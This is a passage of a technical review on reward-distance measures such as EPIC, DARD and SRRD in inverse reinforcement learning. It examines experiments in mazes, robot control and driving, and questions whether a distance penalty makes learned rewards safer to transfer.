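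A more direct check is to vary the assumption in doubt. One could infer a reward function twice from the same demonstrations, for example with discount factors of 0.9 and 0.8, or with the old map and the new one. A large distance between the two reward functions would show that the inferred reward depends on the assumption, but not which assumption is right. The demonstrations may not settle that either. Skalse and Abate cite a result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that one cannot infer both the reward function and the behavioural model from a single dataset, even with a preference for simple explanations.

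Separate runs on the same data can also reveal ambiguity, although EPIC may overstate it. In the coin-toss example, reward functions that differed only by S′-redistribution were 0.70 apart, and Skalse and Abate show that such distances can come arbitrarily close to 1. Demonstrations from an environment with different transition probabilities could help resolve this kind of disagreement.

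## Measurements of whether a small distance predicts good behaviour

The regret bounds are too loose to show how much return an agent loses at a given distance, so researchers have to measure the loss in experiments. In a simulation where they wrote the true reward function themselves, they can measure how far a learned function is from it, train a new policy on the learned function, and score that policy by the true reward. Several groups have done this, but they computed the distances only after reward learning had finished, so their experiments don't test the distance as a penalty during learning.

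### Four learned rewards in a maze

Gleave and colleagues used PointMaze, the maze with a moved wall in which Fu and colleagues had tested AIRL. A policy that works in the training maze runs straight into the wall in the test maze. Gleave and colleagues learned reward functions in four ways:

- Regression fitted a network to the true rewards of sampled transitions.
- Preference comparison fitted a network to labels saying which of two short trajectories was better by the true reward.
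- State-only AIRL inferred a reward that depends only on the state, from 100,000 steps of expert demonstrations.
- State-action AIRL used demonstrations of the same kind but let the reward depend on the action as well.

They measured each function's EPIC distance from the true reward under three coverage distributions, all collected in the training maze. Random coverage came from a policy that takes random actions, expert coverage from a policy trained on the true reward, and mixed coverage from switching between these two policies with a probability of 5% at each step. They then trained nine new policies on each reward function in each maze. The table shows the distances multiplied by 1,000, so the maximum is 1,000 and two uncorrelated functions are 707 apart. Returns closer to zero are better.

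| Reward function | Distance, random coverage | Distance, expert coverage | Distance, mixed coverage | Return, training maze | Return, test maze |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.04 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression | 35.8 | 33.7 | 26.1 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Preferences | 68.7 | 100 | 56.8 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| State-only AIRL | 572 | 520 | 404 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| State-action AIRL | 776 | 930 | 894 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

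The two reward functions close to the true reward produced policies about as good as those trained on the true reward, and the two distant ones produced poor policies. This held in the test maze too, although the distances came only from the training maze. The state-action reward had a distance of 776, which corresponds to a correlation of −0.20 with the true reward, so it tended to be high where the true reward was low.

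However, the table contains only one reward function per method, and these fall into two widely separated groups. Distances below about 100 were harmless here and distances above 400 were not, but the table has no functions in between. The distance also does not predict the order within the better group. Measured under random coverage, the preference reward was about twice as far from the true reward as the regression reward was, but its policies did better in the test maze. They also did better than policies trained on the true reward, which is possible because policy training is imperfect and some reward functions are easier to learn from.

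Gleave and colleagues also measured distance and regret for reward functions saved partway through learning, and found that the two rose and fell together. This is stronger evidence than the final values alone, although it comes from the same maze and four methods.

### Why AIRL's own policies looked fine

In the training maze, the policies that AIRL trained alongside its reward functions returned −5.43 with the state-only reward and −5.05 with the state-action reward, close to the −5.19 of policies trained on the true reward. But policies trained from scratch on the same reward functions, in the same maze, returned −27.3 and −30.7. The nine policies trained from scratch on the state-only reward had almost identical returns, so an unlucky training run does not explain the failure.

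Gleave and colleagues suggest that the learned rewards are reasonable on the transitions AIRL's own policy makes but misleading on the ones a new policy makes. A new policy starts by acting almost at random and needs the reward function to guide it from there. Anyone who judged these reward functions by AIRL's own policies would have accepted them. The EPIC distance exposed the problem without anyone having to train a new policy, but only because the true reward was available.

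ParIRL also trains its policies alongside its reward functions, so good returns from those policies do not show that the reward functions could train a new policy.

The state-only reward's failure conflicts with the result of Fu and colleagues, whose state-only reward transferred to the changed maze. Gleave and colleagues used a different implementation of AIRL with mostly default settings, and kept the best of five runs because the results varied so much. They note that they were evaluating distances, not learning algorithms. Their result is therefore weak evidence about how a carefully tuned AIRL would perform.

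### How much the choice of coverage matters

The EPIC distances of the four learned rewards changed by less than a factor of two across the three coverage distributions, and their order stayed the same. Under random coverage, the state-only AIRL reward was about eight times as far from the true reward as the preference reward was, and under expert coverage about five times as far. With the nearest-point method, the same ratio fell from 96 under random coverage to 2 under expert coverage.

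Gleave and colleagues then tried four deliberately bad coverage distributions. One confined a random policy to a small square that excluded the goal. The regression reward had trained near-perfect policies, but under this distribution it scored 705, about the same as an unrelated function. Narrow coverage can therefore make a good reward function look bad, in this case probably because the true reward varies so little within the square that small errors dominate the correlation.

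The paper's text reports one change of order among these four distributions, but its table shows two. Besides the change inside the square, the two AIRL rewards swap places when coverage comes from a policy that heads for the corner opposite the goal.

### Mirage, a reward designed to defeat the measure

Narrow coverage can also make a bad reward function look good. Gleave and colleagues built a function called Mirage that equals the true reward everywhere except near one state, where it gives a higher reward than at the goal. That state is far from the agent, on the opposite side of the wall. Policies trained on Mirage had returns of −30.4 in the training maze and −29.1 in the test maze, about as bad as those trained on the state-action AIRL reward.

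| Coverage | Distance of Mirage from the true reward (× 1,000) |
|---|---|
| Random | 17.0 |
| Expert | 0.05 |
| Mixed | 397 |

Under random coverage, Mirage looks better than any of the learned reward functions. The 95% interval for its distance from the true reward runs from 3.49 to 35.2, presumably because the estimate depends on how many sampled transitions fall near the mirage state. Under expert coverage, the distance is the same as the estimate for the true reward compared with itself. The difference between Mirage and the true reward shows up only under mixed coverage, because the expert's actions take the agent round the wall and the random ones make it stray from the direct route.

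This is consistent with the regret bound. A policy that settles at the mirage state keeps making transitions that expert coverage almost never includes, so the factor K in the bound is very large and even a tiny distance does not guarantee low regret.

A distance penalty computed on expert-like data has the same weakness. Even if one transition in 1,000 fell near a mirage state, 88% of ParIRL's batches of 128 transitions would include none, and the penalty on those batches would not depend on the rewards there. A new reward function could stay exactly at its target distance from a harmless reference reward while containing a large false bonus outside the expert-like data.

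The rest of the AIRL loss offers some protection. If the policy finds the bonus during training, the discriminator learns that the experts do not make those transitions and lowers the reward for them. But this cannot help with states that the policy reaches only after transfer to another environment. Mixed coverage would address the weakness more directly, and the data would be practical to collect because ParIRL already runs its policies in a simulator.

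*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) measures this under conditions closer to ParIRL's. It studies methods that repeatedly revise a reward function, and compares the best function from each round with the benchmark's own. The EPIC estimates used 1,024 transitions from a competent policy and 128 samples for canonicalising. The rank correlation between distance and benchmark score was −0.08 across MT10, a set of ten robot-arm tasks, and +0.08 across tasks in the MuJoCo physics simulator, where it reached ±0.4 on single tasks.

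The revisions improved the policies without bringing the reward functions closer to the benchmark's. Narrow coverage may partly explain the lack of correlation. Another explanation is that very different reward functions can lead to good behaviour in the same environment, which EPIC's bound allows.

### False bonuses that learning produces

Gleave and colleagues made Mirage by hand, but reward learning can produce similar errors. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023), McKinney, Krueger and colleagues studied rewards learned from preferences between trajectories, not from demonstrations. A policy called the sampler generated the trajectories and trained on the reward function while that function was still being learned. The researchers then froze the reward function and trained a new policy, the relearner, on it from scratch.

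One environment is a 20 × 20 grid divided by a wall into an inside and an outside room, with reward for staying inside. The samplers rarely went outside, so the preference data hardly constrained the learned rewards there, and the networks gave some outside states falsely high rewards. Some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned almost no reward.

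McKinney and colleagues then replaced the single network with the average of five, each trained on its own resampled data. Over 20 seeds, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The averaged rewards varied less in the outside room, so false bonuses there were smaller. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so measuring only their performance would have missed the improvement.

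In HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, McKinney and colleagues increased the sampler's training from one million to eight million steps while keeping the number of preference comparisons at 2,000. Longer training made the samplers better but the relearners worse. They did ten runs of reward learning per setting, with five relearners for each.

They suggest that a well-trained sampler produces mostly good trajectories, leaving little data about the poor behaviour that every new policy starts with. Expert demonstrations also contain little poor behaviour, so this could also help explain AIRL's failures in PointMaze, although AIRL's early policies do supply some for comparison.

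The study also tested a 10 × 10 grid with a reward of 10 in one corner. There, the learned function's EPIC distance from the true reward began to rise after 400,000 steps of sampler training, but the relearners did not get worse. McKinney and colleagues suggest that in such a small environment, the sampler either finds the best policy for each version of the reward function or explores too little for learning to work, which would make a gradual decline unlikely.

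### Using the dynamics to avoid impossible transitions

Broader coverage would expose more false bonuses, but it also relies on a network's output in situations unlike its training data. EPIC already relies on such output when it uses impossible transitions to remove shaping. For example, a home robot never teleports across a room, so the reward a network gives that move is arbitrary.

*Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions*, by Blake Wulfe and colleagues, avoids this problem with the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which replaces EPIC's canonical version with

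C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S″) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S′, A, S″)]

A is a random action, S′ is a state the environment could reach from s, and S″ is one it could reach from s′. The distance is again the Pearson distance between the transformed rewards. Shaping still cancels exactly, even if the model of the dynamics is wrong. Only the last term can involve impossible moves, because S″ follows s′ rather than S′, but these states are usually close together.

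Wulfe and colleagues tested DARD in two environments. In Bouncing Balls, an agent must reach a goal while avoiding moving balls, and in Reacher, a robot arm must reach a target. The table gives each function's distance from the true reward under random coverage, again multiplied by 1,000, and the true return of policies trained on it. "Noise on impossible moves" is a hand-made function that equals a shaped version of the true reward on possible transitions and is random elsewhere.

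| Reward function | Balls: EPIC | Balls: DARD | Balls: return | Reacher: EPIC | Reacher: DARD | Reacher: return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | 0 | 9.61 | 0 | 0 | 82.4 |
| Noise on impossible moves | 642 | 0 | 12.2 | 529 | 0 | 83.4 |
| Regression, trained on shuffled transitions | 14.4 | 12.3 | 11.9 | 27.3 | 30.9 | 80.4 |
| Regression, trained on real transitions | 690 | 28.4 | 12.0 | 182 | 49.7 | 82.3 |
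| Preferences | 697 | 110 | 10.8 | 165 | 63.5 | 32.8 |

In Bouncing Balls, EPIC gives the ordinary regression reward almost the same distance as an unrelated function, although policies trained on the regression reward did better than those trained on the true reward. Training the network on shuffled transitions like those EPIC evaluates reduces the distance from 690 to 14.4 and hardly changes the return, so most of the original distance comes from arbitrary outputs on impossible moves. The experiment somewhat favours DARD because the researchers chose input features that they expected to cause errors on such moves.

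In Reacher, EPIC places the preference reward slightly closer to the true reward than the regression reward, although policies trained on the preference reward earned less than half as much. The gap of 17 is only about one and a half times its standard error, so it is fairer to say that EPIC fails to separate the two. DARD ranks them correctly, but its values do not indicate the size of the loss. An increase in DARD distance from 30.9 to 49.7 came with almost no change in return, while an increase from 49.7 to 63.5 came with a 60% drop.

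A broader test in Reacher used 128 reward functions with random weights on three components: distance from the target, size of the action and reaching the target. Smaller DARD distances generally went with higher returns. Much of this pattern came from whether a function rewarded or penalised reaching the target. Penalising it is a large error that almost any sensible measure should detect.

DARD did badly in PointMaze. For a regression reward under random coverage, it gave a distance of 195, compared with 14.8 for EPIC. Wulfe and colleagues explain that the agent moves so little at each step that all the transitions DARD compares have nearly equal true rewards, so small errors in the network dominate. When they made each time step five times as long, the distances were 16.3 for DARD and 6.34 for EPIC.

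DARD also needs a model of the dynamics. In most of Wulfe and colleagues' tests, a learned model worked almost as well as the real one, but they warn about rare events. A model learned from ordinary driving might never predict a collision. DARD could then find no difference between two reward functions that disagree only about collisions, unless the coverage data included collisions.

DARD has a further limitation as a penalty meant to make transfer safer, because it assumes that the dynamics will stay much the same. It avoids impossible transitions, but a new environment might make those transitions possible.

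### Distances from sparse samples

DARD still assumes that rewards are available for most of the transitions it needs. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, by Clement Nyanhongo and colleagues, addresses cases where they are unavailable. A 10 × 10 grid has at least 10,000 combinations of a starting state, an action and a next state, but an agent that moves only to neighbouring cells can make fewer than 400 of them. If a dataset records rewards only for transitions that occurred, most of the terms in EPIC's averages are missing and shaping no longer cancels.

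Nyanhongo and colleagues illustrate the problem with eight states and 1,000 random potentials. The canonical reward for one transition should be the same for every potential, since only the shaping changes. Its standard deviation is 0 when every transition is available, 2.84 when a third are missing and 7.36 when 77% are missing.

Their Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance (SRRD) uses a longer formula:

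C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S₁) − R(s, A, S₂) − γR(S₃, A, S₄) + γ²R(S₁, A, S₅) − γR(S₂, A, S₆) + γR(S₃, A, S₆) − γ²R(S₄, A, S₅)]

The states in the formula are as follows:

- S₁ follows s′, and S₂ is a non-terminal state that follows s.
- S₃ is any starting state in the sample, and S₄ follows S₃.
- S₅ follows S₁, and S₆ follows S₂.

The first three terms in the brackets play the same role as EPIC's corrections but use states that do follow one another. Because S₁ to S₄ have different distributions, these terms leave some shaping behind, which the other four terms cancel. Most of the terms need only the kinds of transitions found in the data.

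Nyanhongo and colleagues also derive upper limits on how much shaping can remain when some transitions are missing. SRRD's limit is a third of EPIC's and half of DARD's, but a smaller upper limit does not guarantee that SRRD's error is smaller in every case.

Simulations on 20 × 20 grids compared a reward function with a shaped copy of itself, so the correct distance was 0. Each setting had 200 trials. SRRD came close to 0 with fewer sampled transitions than EPIC or DARD. When the agent could move only to neighbouring cells, coverage stayed below 10% and EPIC did almost as badly as a correlation with no correction for shaping.

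A further experiment used the distances to identify which agent had produced a set of trajectories. The researchers computed a reward function for each set, then labelled each test function with the most common label among its nearest neighbours. The experiment covered seven domains, including StarCraft II and hospital records, with four kinds of reward function in each. SRRD was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of the 28 combinations of domain and reward function, and than DARD in 24. For rewards inferred by AIRL, average accuracy across the seven domains was 71.3% with plain correlation, 73.7% with EPIC, 74.1% with DARD and 77.2% with SRRD.

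These results show that SRRD recognises equivalent rewards and distinguishes between agents. Nyanhongo and colleagues did not train policies on the rewards, so the results do not show whether SRRD predicts a policy's return. Reward functions inferred from the same agent could also be similar because they share an error.

The missing-reward problem matters less for a penalty like ParIRL's, because the reward function is a network that gives a value for any transition. But those values are not guaranteed to be accurate.

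### What the correlations show when there is no true reward

The 2025 survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends distance metrics for offline evaluation when the data include true rewards, but IRL is for cases where they do not. Results in PointMaze show that closeness to the true reward can predict good behaviour when coverage is broad enough. A penalty instead controls closeness to a reference reward, so the finding applies only to the extent that the reference is close to the true reward.

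Mirage is an example of how two reward functions can agree closely even though one of them sends the agent to the wrong place. Under random coverage, Mirage is 17.0 from the true reward and the regression reward is 35.8 from it, so by the triangle inequality the two functions are at most 52.8 apart. An observer without the true reward would have no reason to suspect a problem. Under mixed coverage, the two functions are at least 371 apart, which would reveal a problem but not which function to trust.

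Wulfe and colleagues describe a use for reward distances that does not require the true reward. If a system regularly retrains its reward function on new data, and an earlier version has worked well in deployment, a small distance between the old and new versions would support deploying the new one. A large distance would be a reason to inspect the cases where they differ. The evidence for the old version is its record in deployment, and ParIRL's reference rewards have no such record.

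That procedure also uses the distance to check a reward function that was trained without it, whereas a penalty makes the distance part of the training objective. The correlation in PointMaze was measured on reward functions trained without such a penalty, and it may be weaker for functions trained with one.

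## Training experiments with an EPIC term in the loss

Three groups have included an EPIC distance in the training loss instead of using it only to compare reward functions. Only ParIRL infers the reference rewards from which the distance is measured. In the other two methods, the researchers supply the reference, which is either a known task reward or a set of labels. None of the groups set out to test a safety measure.

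### ParIRL's results against AIRL

Kim and colleagues tested ParIRL in six simulated control tasks, each with competing objectives. In MO-Car, a car moves along a line, and the objectives are speed and low energy use. MO-Swimmer, MO-Cheetah and MO-Ant have the same objectives, but with simulated robots that have two, six and eight motors. In MO-AntXY, the objectives are the eight-motor robot's speeds in two directions, and in MO-Car* they are a vehicle's speeds in three directions.

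The experts were policies that Kim and colleagues trained on the true rewards with PGMORL, a multi-objective algorithm. They kept the data from two experts with different preferences, and after that used the true rewards only to score the results. For comparison, they ran six imitation and IRL algorithms, including AIRL, on mixtures of the two datasets. Each algorithm learned from one mixture per preference and produced as many policies as ParIRL.

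The main score is hypervolume, which for two objectives is an area. Each policy's returns on the two objectives define a rectangle with one corner at a fixed reference point, and the hypervolume is the area that all the rectangles cover, counting overlaps once. If one policy has a return of 3 on speed and 1 on energy, another has 1 and 3, and the reference point is zero on both, the rectangles cover an area of 5. Adding a compromise policy with a return of 2 on each objective raises the hypervolume to 6, while adding one with a return of 1 on each leaves it at 5.

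The table shows hypervolumes averaged over three random seeds. "Distilled" is the diffusion model that Kim and colleagues trained on all of ParIRL's trajectories, and "Oracle" is PGMORL with access to the true rewards.

| Task | AIRL | ParIRL | ParIRL, distilled | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MO-Car | 5.01 | 5.37 | 5.89 | 6.06 |
| MO-Swimmer | 3.83 | 4.56 | 4.96 | 5.60 |
| MO-Cheetah | 4.25 | 4.97 | 5.27 | 5.09 |
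| MO-Ant | 4.08 | 4.71 | 4.99 | 6.30 |
| MO-AntXY | 4.49 | 5.37 | 5.61 | 6.78 |
| MO-Car* (three objectives) | 1.88 | 1.87 | 2.79 | 2.89 |

In the five two-objective tasks, ParIRL beat AIRL by 7% to 20% before distillation, and these differences are larger than the spread between seeds. Its policies also left smaller gaps along the frontier. ParIRL needed only 13% to 25% of the training steps that the IRL baselines did, because each new policy starts from an earlier one.

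With three objectives, ParIRL only matched AIRL, although Kim and colleagues claim superiority there too. Their average gain of 15.6% covers only the two-objective tasks, and including the three-objective task lowers it to 12.9%. Distillation then raised the three-objective score by almost half, but that phase doesn't use the distance penalty. Some of the increase may come from having more policies. Six steps with three experts give only 18 policies to cover a surface of possible trade-offs, whereas the diffusion model can produce a policy for any preference.

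The scoring may also favour ParIRL. Before computing hypervolume, Kim and colleagues removed policies that were out of order, such as a policy for a user who prefers speed that was slower than its neighbour. Removing a policy can never increase the hypervolume, and AIRL probably lost more policies than ParIRL. In MO-Cheetah, AIRL's coherence score, which is the share of policy pairs in the right order, was 0.77, compared with 0.92 for ParIRL. The rule makes sense if users choose policies by preference, but the gap in hypervolume then partly reflects ordering.

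### What the ablations show about the penalty

An ablation changes or removes one component of a method to see how much it contributes. In their ablations, Kim and colleagues replaced EPIC with two simpler distances, removed the recursion, and replaced the target distances with a weighted sum. The table compares these results with AIRL's and shows the spread across seeds.

| Method | MO-Cheetah | MO-AntXY |
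|---|---|---|
| AIRL on mixed data | 4.25 ± 0.06 | 4.49 ± 0.19 |
| ParIRL with mean squared error | 3.37 ± 0.08 | 2.28 ± 0.07 |
| ParIRL with Pearson distance | 4.02 ± 0.23 | 4.96 ± 0.11 |
| ParIRL with EPIC, no recursion | 4.17 ± 0.14 | 4.10 ± 0.23 |
| ParIRL with a weighted sum of EPIC distances | 4.34 ± 0.13 | not tested |
| Full ParIRL | 4.97 ± 0.13 | 5.37 ± 0.09 |

ParIRL performed much worse than AIRL when it used mean squared error as the distance. One likely reason is that mean squared error is sensitive to scale and shaping, but the rule for setting the targets may also have contributed. ParIRL makes the two targets add up to the distance between the reference rewards, which suits a distance that satisfies the triangle inequality, but mean squared error doesn't satisfy it.

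For example, suppose the mean squared error between R₁ and R₂ is 1, and the targets are 0.01 from R₁ and 0.99 from R₂. The distances are the square roots of these targets, 0.1 and 0.995. Moving 0.1 from R₁ towards R₂ would reduce the squared error from R₂ to 0.81, far below its target. A reward function that meets both targets moves only 0.01 towards R₂, and nearly all of the change goes sideways, towards something that neither expert demonstrated. If Kim and colleagues applied the same rule in this ablation, they tested a mismatched rule as well as a poor distance.

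Pearson distance gives a fairer comparison because it differs from EPIC only in omitting the step that removes shaping. This step should matter because the rewards that AIRL learns contain a shaping term. Using EPIC instead of Pearson distance increased the hypervolume by 0.95 in MO-Cheetah and 0.41 in MO-AntXY. In MO-AntXY, the Pearson version already beat AIRL, so removing shaping accounts for about half of ParIRL's advantage there.

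Without recursion, the EPIC penalty did not improve on AIRL, with about the same score in MO-Cheetah and a lower one in MO-AntXY. Of the versions tested, the non-recursive one is closest to the proposed safeguard, which would add the penalty to a single round of IRL. However, it was meant to produce a range of compromises rather than one reliable reward function.

ParIRL's score also depends on the form of the penalty. When a weighted sum of distances replaced target distances, with recursion and EPIC kept, the score in MO-Cheetah was only 0.09 above AIRL's. In MO-Car, the same change lowered the score from 5.37 to 5.10, compared with 5.01 for AIRL. Kim and colleagues report an average benefit of 8.85% from target distances, calculated as a share of the full method's score. Relative to the weighted sum's score, the gain is 9.9%.

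Good results therefore required EPIC, recursion and target distances together. But Kim and colleagues didn't try recursion without a penalty, with the penalty's weight β set to 0. The two runs in each step would then have the same loss and the same data from the previous policies, and would differ only in their starting points. Given enough training, both should end up imitating the same mixture. But ParIRL trains its later steps only briefly, so the runs might stop at different points before then and still give a useful range of policies. The low scores for squared error show that a bad penalty can do harm, but they don't show that a good penalty is better than none.

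### Driving styles, and the tests that are missing

Kim and colleagues also applied ParIRL to driving in the CARLA simulator. They took demonstrations from CARLA's built-in driver, changing its maximum speed to create a comfort mode and a sport mode. The comfort driver stays in its lane, while the sport driver accelerates and changes lanes to overtake. ParIRL produced styles between these two. Those closer to sport mode were faster, used more energy and changed lanes up to twice. One intermediate style kept a moderate speed and changed lanes once.

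This shows that the method can produce recognisable compromises from camera and lidar input. Kim and colleagues don't compare the result with other methods or report collisions, so it provides little evidence about safety.

Several tests that matter for a safeguard are missing from the experiments:

- **No penalty within the recursion.** Without such a run, the contribution of the penalty itself is unknown.
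- **Changed dynamics.** The policies were scored in the environment where they had trained, which says little about transfer.
- **Distance from the true reward.** Kim and colleagues had the true rewards and could have checked whether the penalty brought the inferred ones closer to them, but they report only the policies' returns.
- **Flawed demonstrations.** The experts in the control tasks had trained on the true rewards, so none had false beliefs or habitual biases.

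The experiments also didn't test the final reward functions by freezing them and training new policies on them from scratch. AIRL's rewards failed that test in PointMaze even though the policies trained alongside them did well.

### Matching a skill to a known reward

*Skill-Based Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Reward Matching*, by Ademi Adeniji, Amber Xie and Pieter Abbeel (2022), uses EPIC to choose between behaviours that a robot has already learned. The robot first practises without a task and learns skills such as pushing a block in different directions. A list of numbers, z, selects the skill, and the policy chooses actions based on the state and z.

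The same practice phase trains a network that scores how well a transition fits a given skill. For each z, this network acts as a reward function, written R_skill(·, z). When the robot receives a task with a known reward function R_task, Intrinsic Reward Matching (IRM) looks for the skill whose reward is closest to it:

z* = the z that minimises EPIC(R_skill(·, z), R_task)

The robot then uses the policy for z*, which it can later improve by training on the task reward. The search changes only z, not the network's weights, and requires no trials in the environment. IRM estimates the distance using states drawn at random within the rough limits of the workspace, and uses 1,024 samples to remove shaping.

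Adeniji and colleagues tried three search methods. The simplest draws 100 random skills and keeps the one with the smallest EPIC distance. The cross-entropy method draws 1,000, keeps the best 100, draws new ones near those, and repeats this for five rounds. Gradient descent adjusts z to reduce the EPIC distance over 5,000 steps.

The table gives the reward that the chosen skill earned before any further training, averaged over three seeds. In the Fetch tasks, a robot arm reaches for a target or pushes a block. In the Franka Kitchen tasks, an arm moves a kettle, opens cabinets or flips a switch. Two of the comparison methods each run ten skills, either picked at random or evenly spaced, in the environment and choose the best.

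| Task | IRM, cross-entropy | IRM, gradient descent | Trials of random skills | Trials of evenly spaced skills | One random skill, no trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch: reach | 95.9 | 87.5 | 85.0 | 97.3 | 16.7 |
| Fetch: push | 80.2 | 73.1 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 51.5 |
| Kitchen: kettle | 105 | 96.2 | 105 | 89.1 | 18.7 |
| Kitchen: slide cabinet | 5.00 | 5.00 | 4.81 | 3.51 | 2.00 |
| Kitchen: hinge cabinet | 175 | 175 | 175 | 175 | 7.02 |
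| Kitchen: light switch | 182 | 187 | 190 | 141 | 53.7 |

Choosing skills by EPIC worked about as well as choosing them by trial, without having to run the trials. Results varied more on longer tasks, where the robot had to use several skills in sequence. When the robot had to push a block round a barrier, choosing by EPIC with gradient descent scored 88.2 in the hard version and 57.5 in the easy one, while choosing by trial scored 65.4 and 65.5.

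Adeniji and colleagues also replaced EPIC with simpler distances. IRM scored 21.0 with EPIC, 8.71 with the average absolute difference and 7.87 with the squared difference. Letting the algorithm learn a scaling factor reduced the last two scores to 5.51 and 3.95, so EPIC's advantage doesn't come simply from allowing for differences in scale.

The choice of coverage distribution had an even larger effect. IRM scored about 21 when the researchers drew states from the whole workspace. When every coordinate fell between 0 and 1, which misses much of the workspace in most environments, it scored 5.9 or 2.9, depending on how they drew the samples for removing shaping. When only the samples for removing shaping came from this narrow range, IRM scored 16.3. ParIRL's expert-like data could also lower performance by covering too little of the state space.

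A very sparse task reward also made the distance uninformative. In a task on a square with sides of length 1, Adeniji and colleagues gave a reward only within a certain radius of the goal. The distance was usable with a radius of 0.07 but not with 0.03. Of 1,000 states drawn uniformly, about 15 would fall within the larger circle and only about three within the smaller one, so the estimate would rest on very few rewarded states.

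Gradient descent failed in one ablation, where z had 64 dimensions. It scored 1.68, while the cross-entropy method scored 21.9. Adeniji and colleagues attribute the failure to the step size, which they never tuned. This is only one case, but it shows that gradient descent can miss a good minimum of the EPIC distance.

### Why a trusted reference makes a difference

ParIRL's penalty cannot reduce the error in its reference rewards. IRM avoids this problem if the task reward is correct, because it then minimises the distance from the true reward. The regret bound by Gleave and colleagues depends on this distance, so reducing it lowers the bound.

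A known reward also makes mistakes easy to detect. Adeniji and colleagues ran the chosen skills, scored them by the task reward, and found a strong negative correlation between distance and score in the flat-square task. IRL users normally have no true reward to check against.

IRM's search is also much more constrained than IRL's, because it can select only from the rewards that the practice phase produced. This leaves little room for a false bonus in states outside the coverage data. An algorithm that adjusts all the weights of a reward network can create one much more easily. IRM's success is therefore good evidence that EPIC can work as a training objective, but weak evidence that a penalty based on inferred references would make IRL safer.

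### Training a reward network on labelled videos

No later published experiment seems to reuse ParIRL's penalty, although one may have been missed. Recent work such as *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* uses EPIC to evaluate rewards, not to train them.

*Subtask-Aware Visual Reward Learning from Segmented Demonstrations* (Kim, Heo and colleagues, 2025) introduces REDS, a later method that trains a reward network using EPIC. REDS learns from videos of a robot completing a task, with each frame labelled with the number of the current subtask. When opening a door, for example, frames of the arm reaching for the handle have a lower number than frames of it pulling the door. REDS treats these numbers as the true reward and minimises the EPIC distance between them and the network's output.

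The network's reward depends only on what the camera shows, not on the previous state or the action. Removing shaping therefore only subtracts the average reward, and the EPIC term becomes a Pearson distance. *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the same simplification to evaluate rewards computed from images. So REDS tests whether training on a correlation works, but not whether removing shaping helps.

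A small EPIC distance wasn't enough by itself. The label stays the same throughout a subtask, so a reward function that matched the labels perfectly would also be constant within each subtask and wouldn't indicate to the robot that its arm was getting closer to the handle. Kim, Heo and colleagues added a term that makes the reward rise over the course of an expert video, and another that helps the network identify the current subtask. Removing the first of these terms made the trained agents worse, as did replacing EPIC with ordinary regression to the labels, which has to reproduce their exact values. These comparisons covered two tasks, opening a door and opening a drawer, with eight runs each.

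After training the network on 50 expert videos per task, they also trained an agent on its rewards, automatically labelled the agent's failed attempts and trained the network further on those. The network's accuracy at identifying subtasks in unsuccessful attempts rose from 71% to 91%, and agents trained on the updated rewards did better. This fits the earlier evidence that expert data alone provide too little coverage.

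Unlike in ParIRL's experiments, the researchers then trained new agents on the finished reward functions. In eight simulated tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, these agents learned faster than agents trained on rewards from other methods. On a real robot assembling a table, 150 episodes of practice with REDS raised the average number of completed subtasks from 1.10 to 2.45. Two other reward-learning methods reached 1.25 and 1.10.

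The distances were a poor guide to success. On videos held back from training, the REDS reward for table assembly was only 0.07 from the labels, but the robot still completed fewer than three subtasks on average. In four Meta-World tasks, the REDS rewards were between 0.43 and 0.51 from the labels, even though training had minimised this distance on other data, and between 0.47 and 0.54 from the benchmark's hand-written rewards. The largest distance from a hand-written reward was for Push, yet agents trained on the REDS reward did better at that task than agents trained on the hand-written one. In PointMaze, AIRL's state-only reward was at a similar distance from the true reward but produced poor policies.

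REDS also did well in some transfer tests. After training on three tasks involving doors and drawers, the network provided useful rewards for closing a door and a window when given only a new text instruction. It also worked when the lighting and table position changed, and when a different robot arm performed a task. These tests didn't include a version without the EPIC term, so they don't show how much the term contributed to transfer.

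Like IRM, REDS depends on a reference from outside the learning process. People or hand-written code labelled the expert videos, and someone could check those labels for mistakes. But if the labels reward the wrong outcome, training the network to minimise the distance reproduces the error.

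## Experiments with other remedies for the same error

A distance penalty is one response to reward functions that fit the demonstrations but fail elsewhere. Some researchers add a different penalty or make several tasks share part of their reward. Others change what the reward function has to achieve, or collect different demonstrations. The most informative test of any of these remedies is to freeze the inferred reward function, train a new policy on it in a situation the demonstrations did not cover, and score that policy by the true reward.

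Only some of the studies ran this test, and they used different tasks, so their scores do not show which remedy works best. None of the experiments described here included an EPIC penalty.

### Pulling related tasks towards their mean

A robot that has learned to grasp many kinds of cup should need few demonstrations to learn to grasp a bowl. Gleave and Habryka (2018), in *Multi-task Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build this idea into the loss. Each task i has its own reward weights θᵢ, and the algorithm maximises

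(sum of the log-probabilities of task i's demonstrations) − ½λ‖θᵢ − θ̄‖²

where θ̄ is the mean of the current weights across all the tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper prints a plus sign before the penalty, which would push the tasks apart, but its gradient has the sign given here.

The penalty is equivalent to a Gaussian prior. It assumes, before seeing any demonstrations, that each weight comes from a normal distribution centred on the mean across tasks, with variance 1/λ. The logarithm of the prior's density is −½λ(θᵢ − θ̄)² plus a constant, so maximising the sum of this term and the log-probability of the demonstrations gives the most probable weights given the demonstrations and the prior. When λ is 0.1, the prior's standard deviation is about 3.2.

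The gradient shows what happens to parts of the environment that the demonstrations say little about. In a grid where every cell has its own weight, the gradient is zero when

θᵢ = θ̄ + (visits in the demonstrations − visits the model expects) / λ

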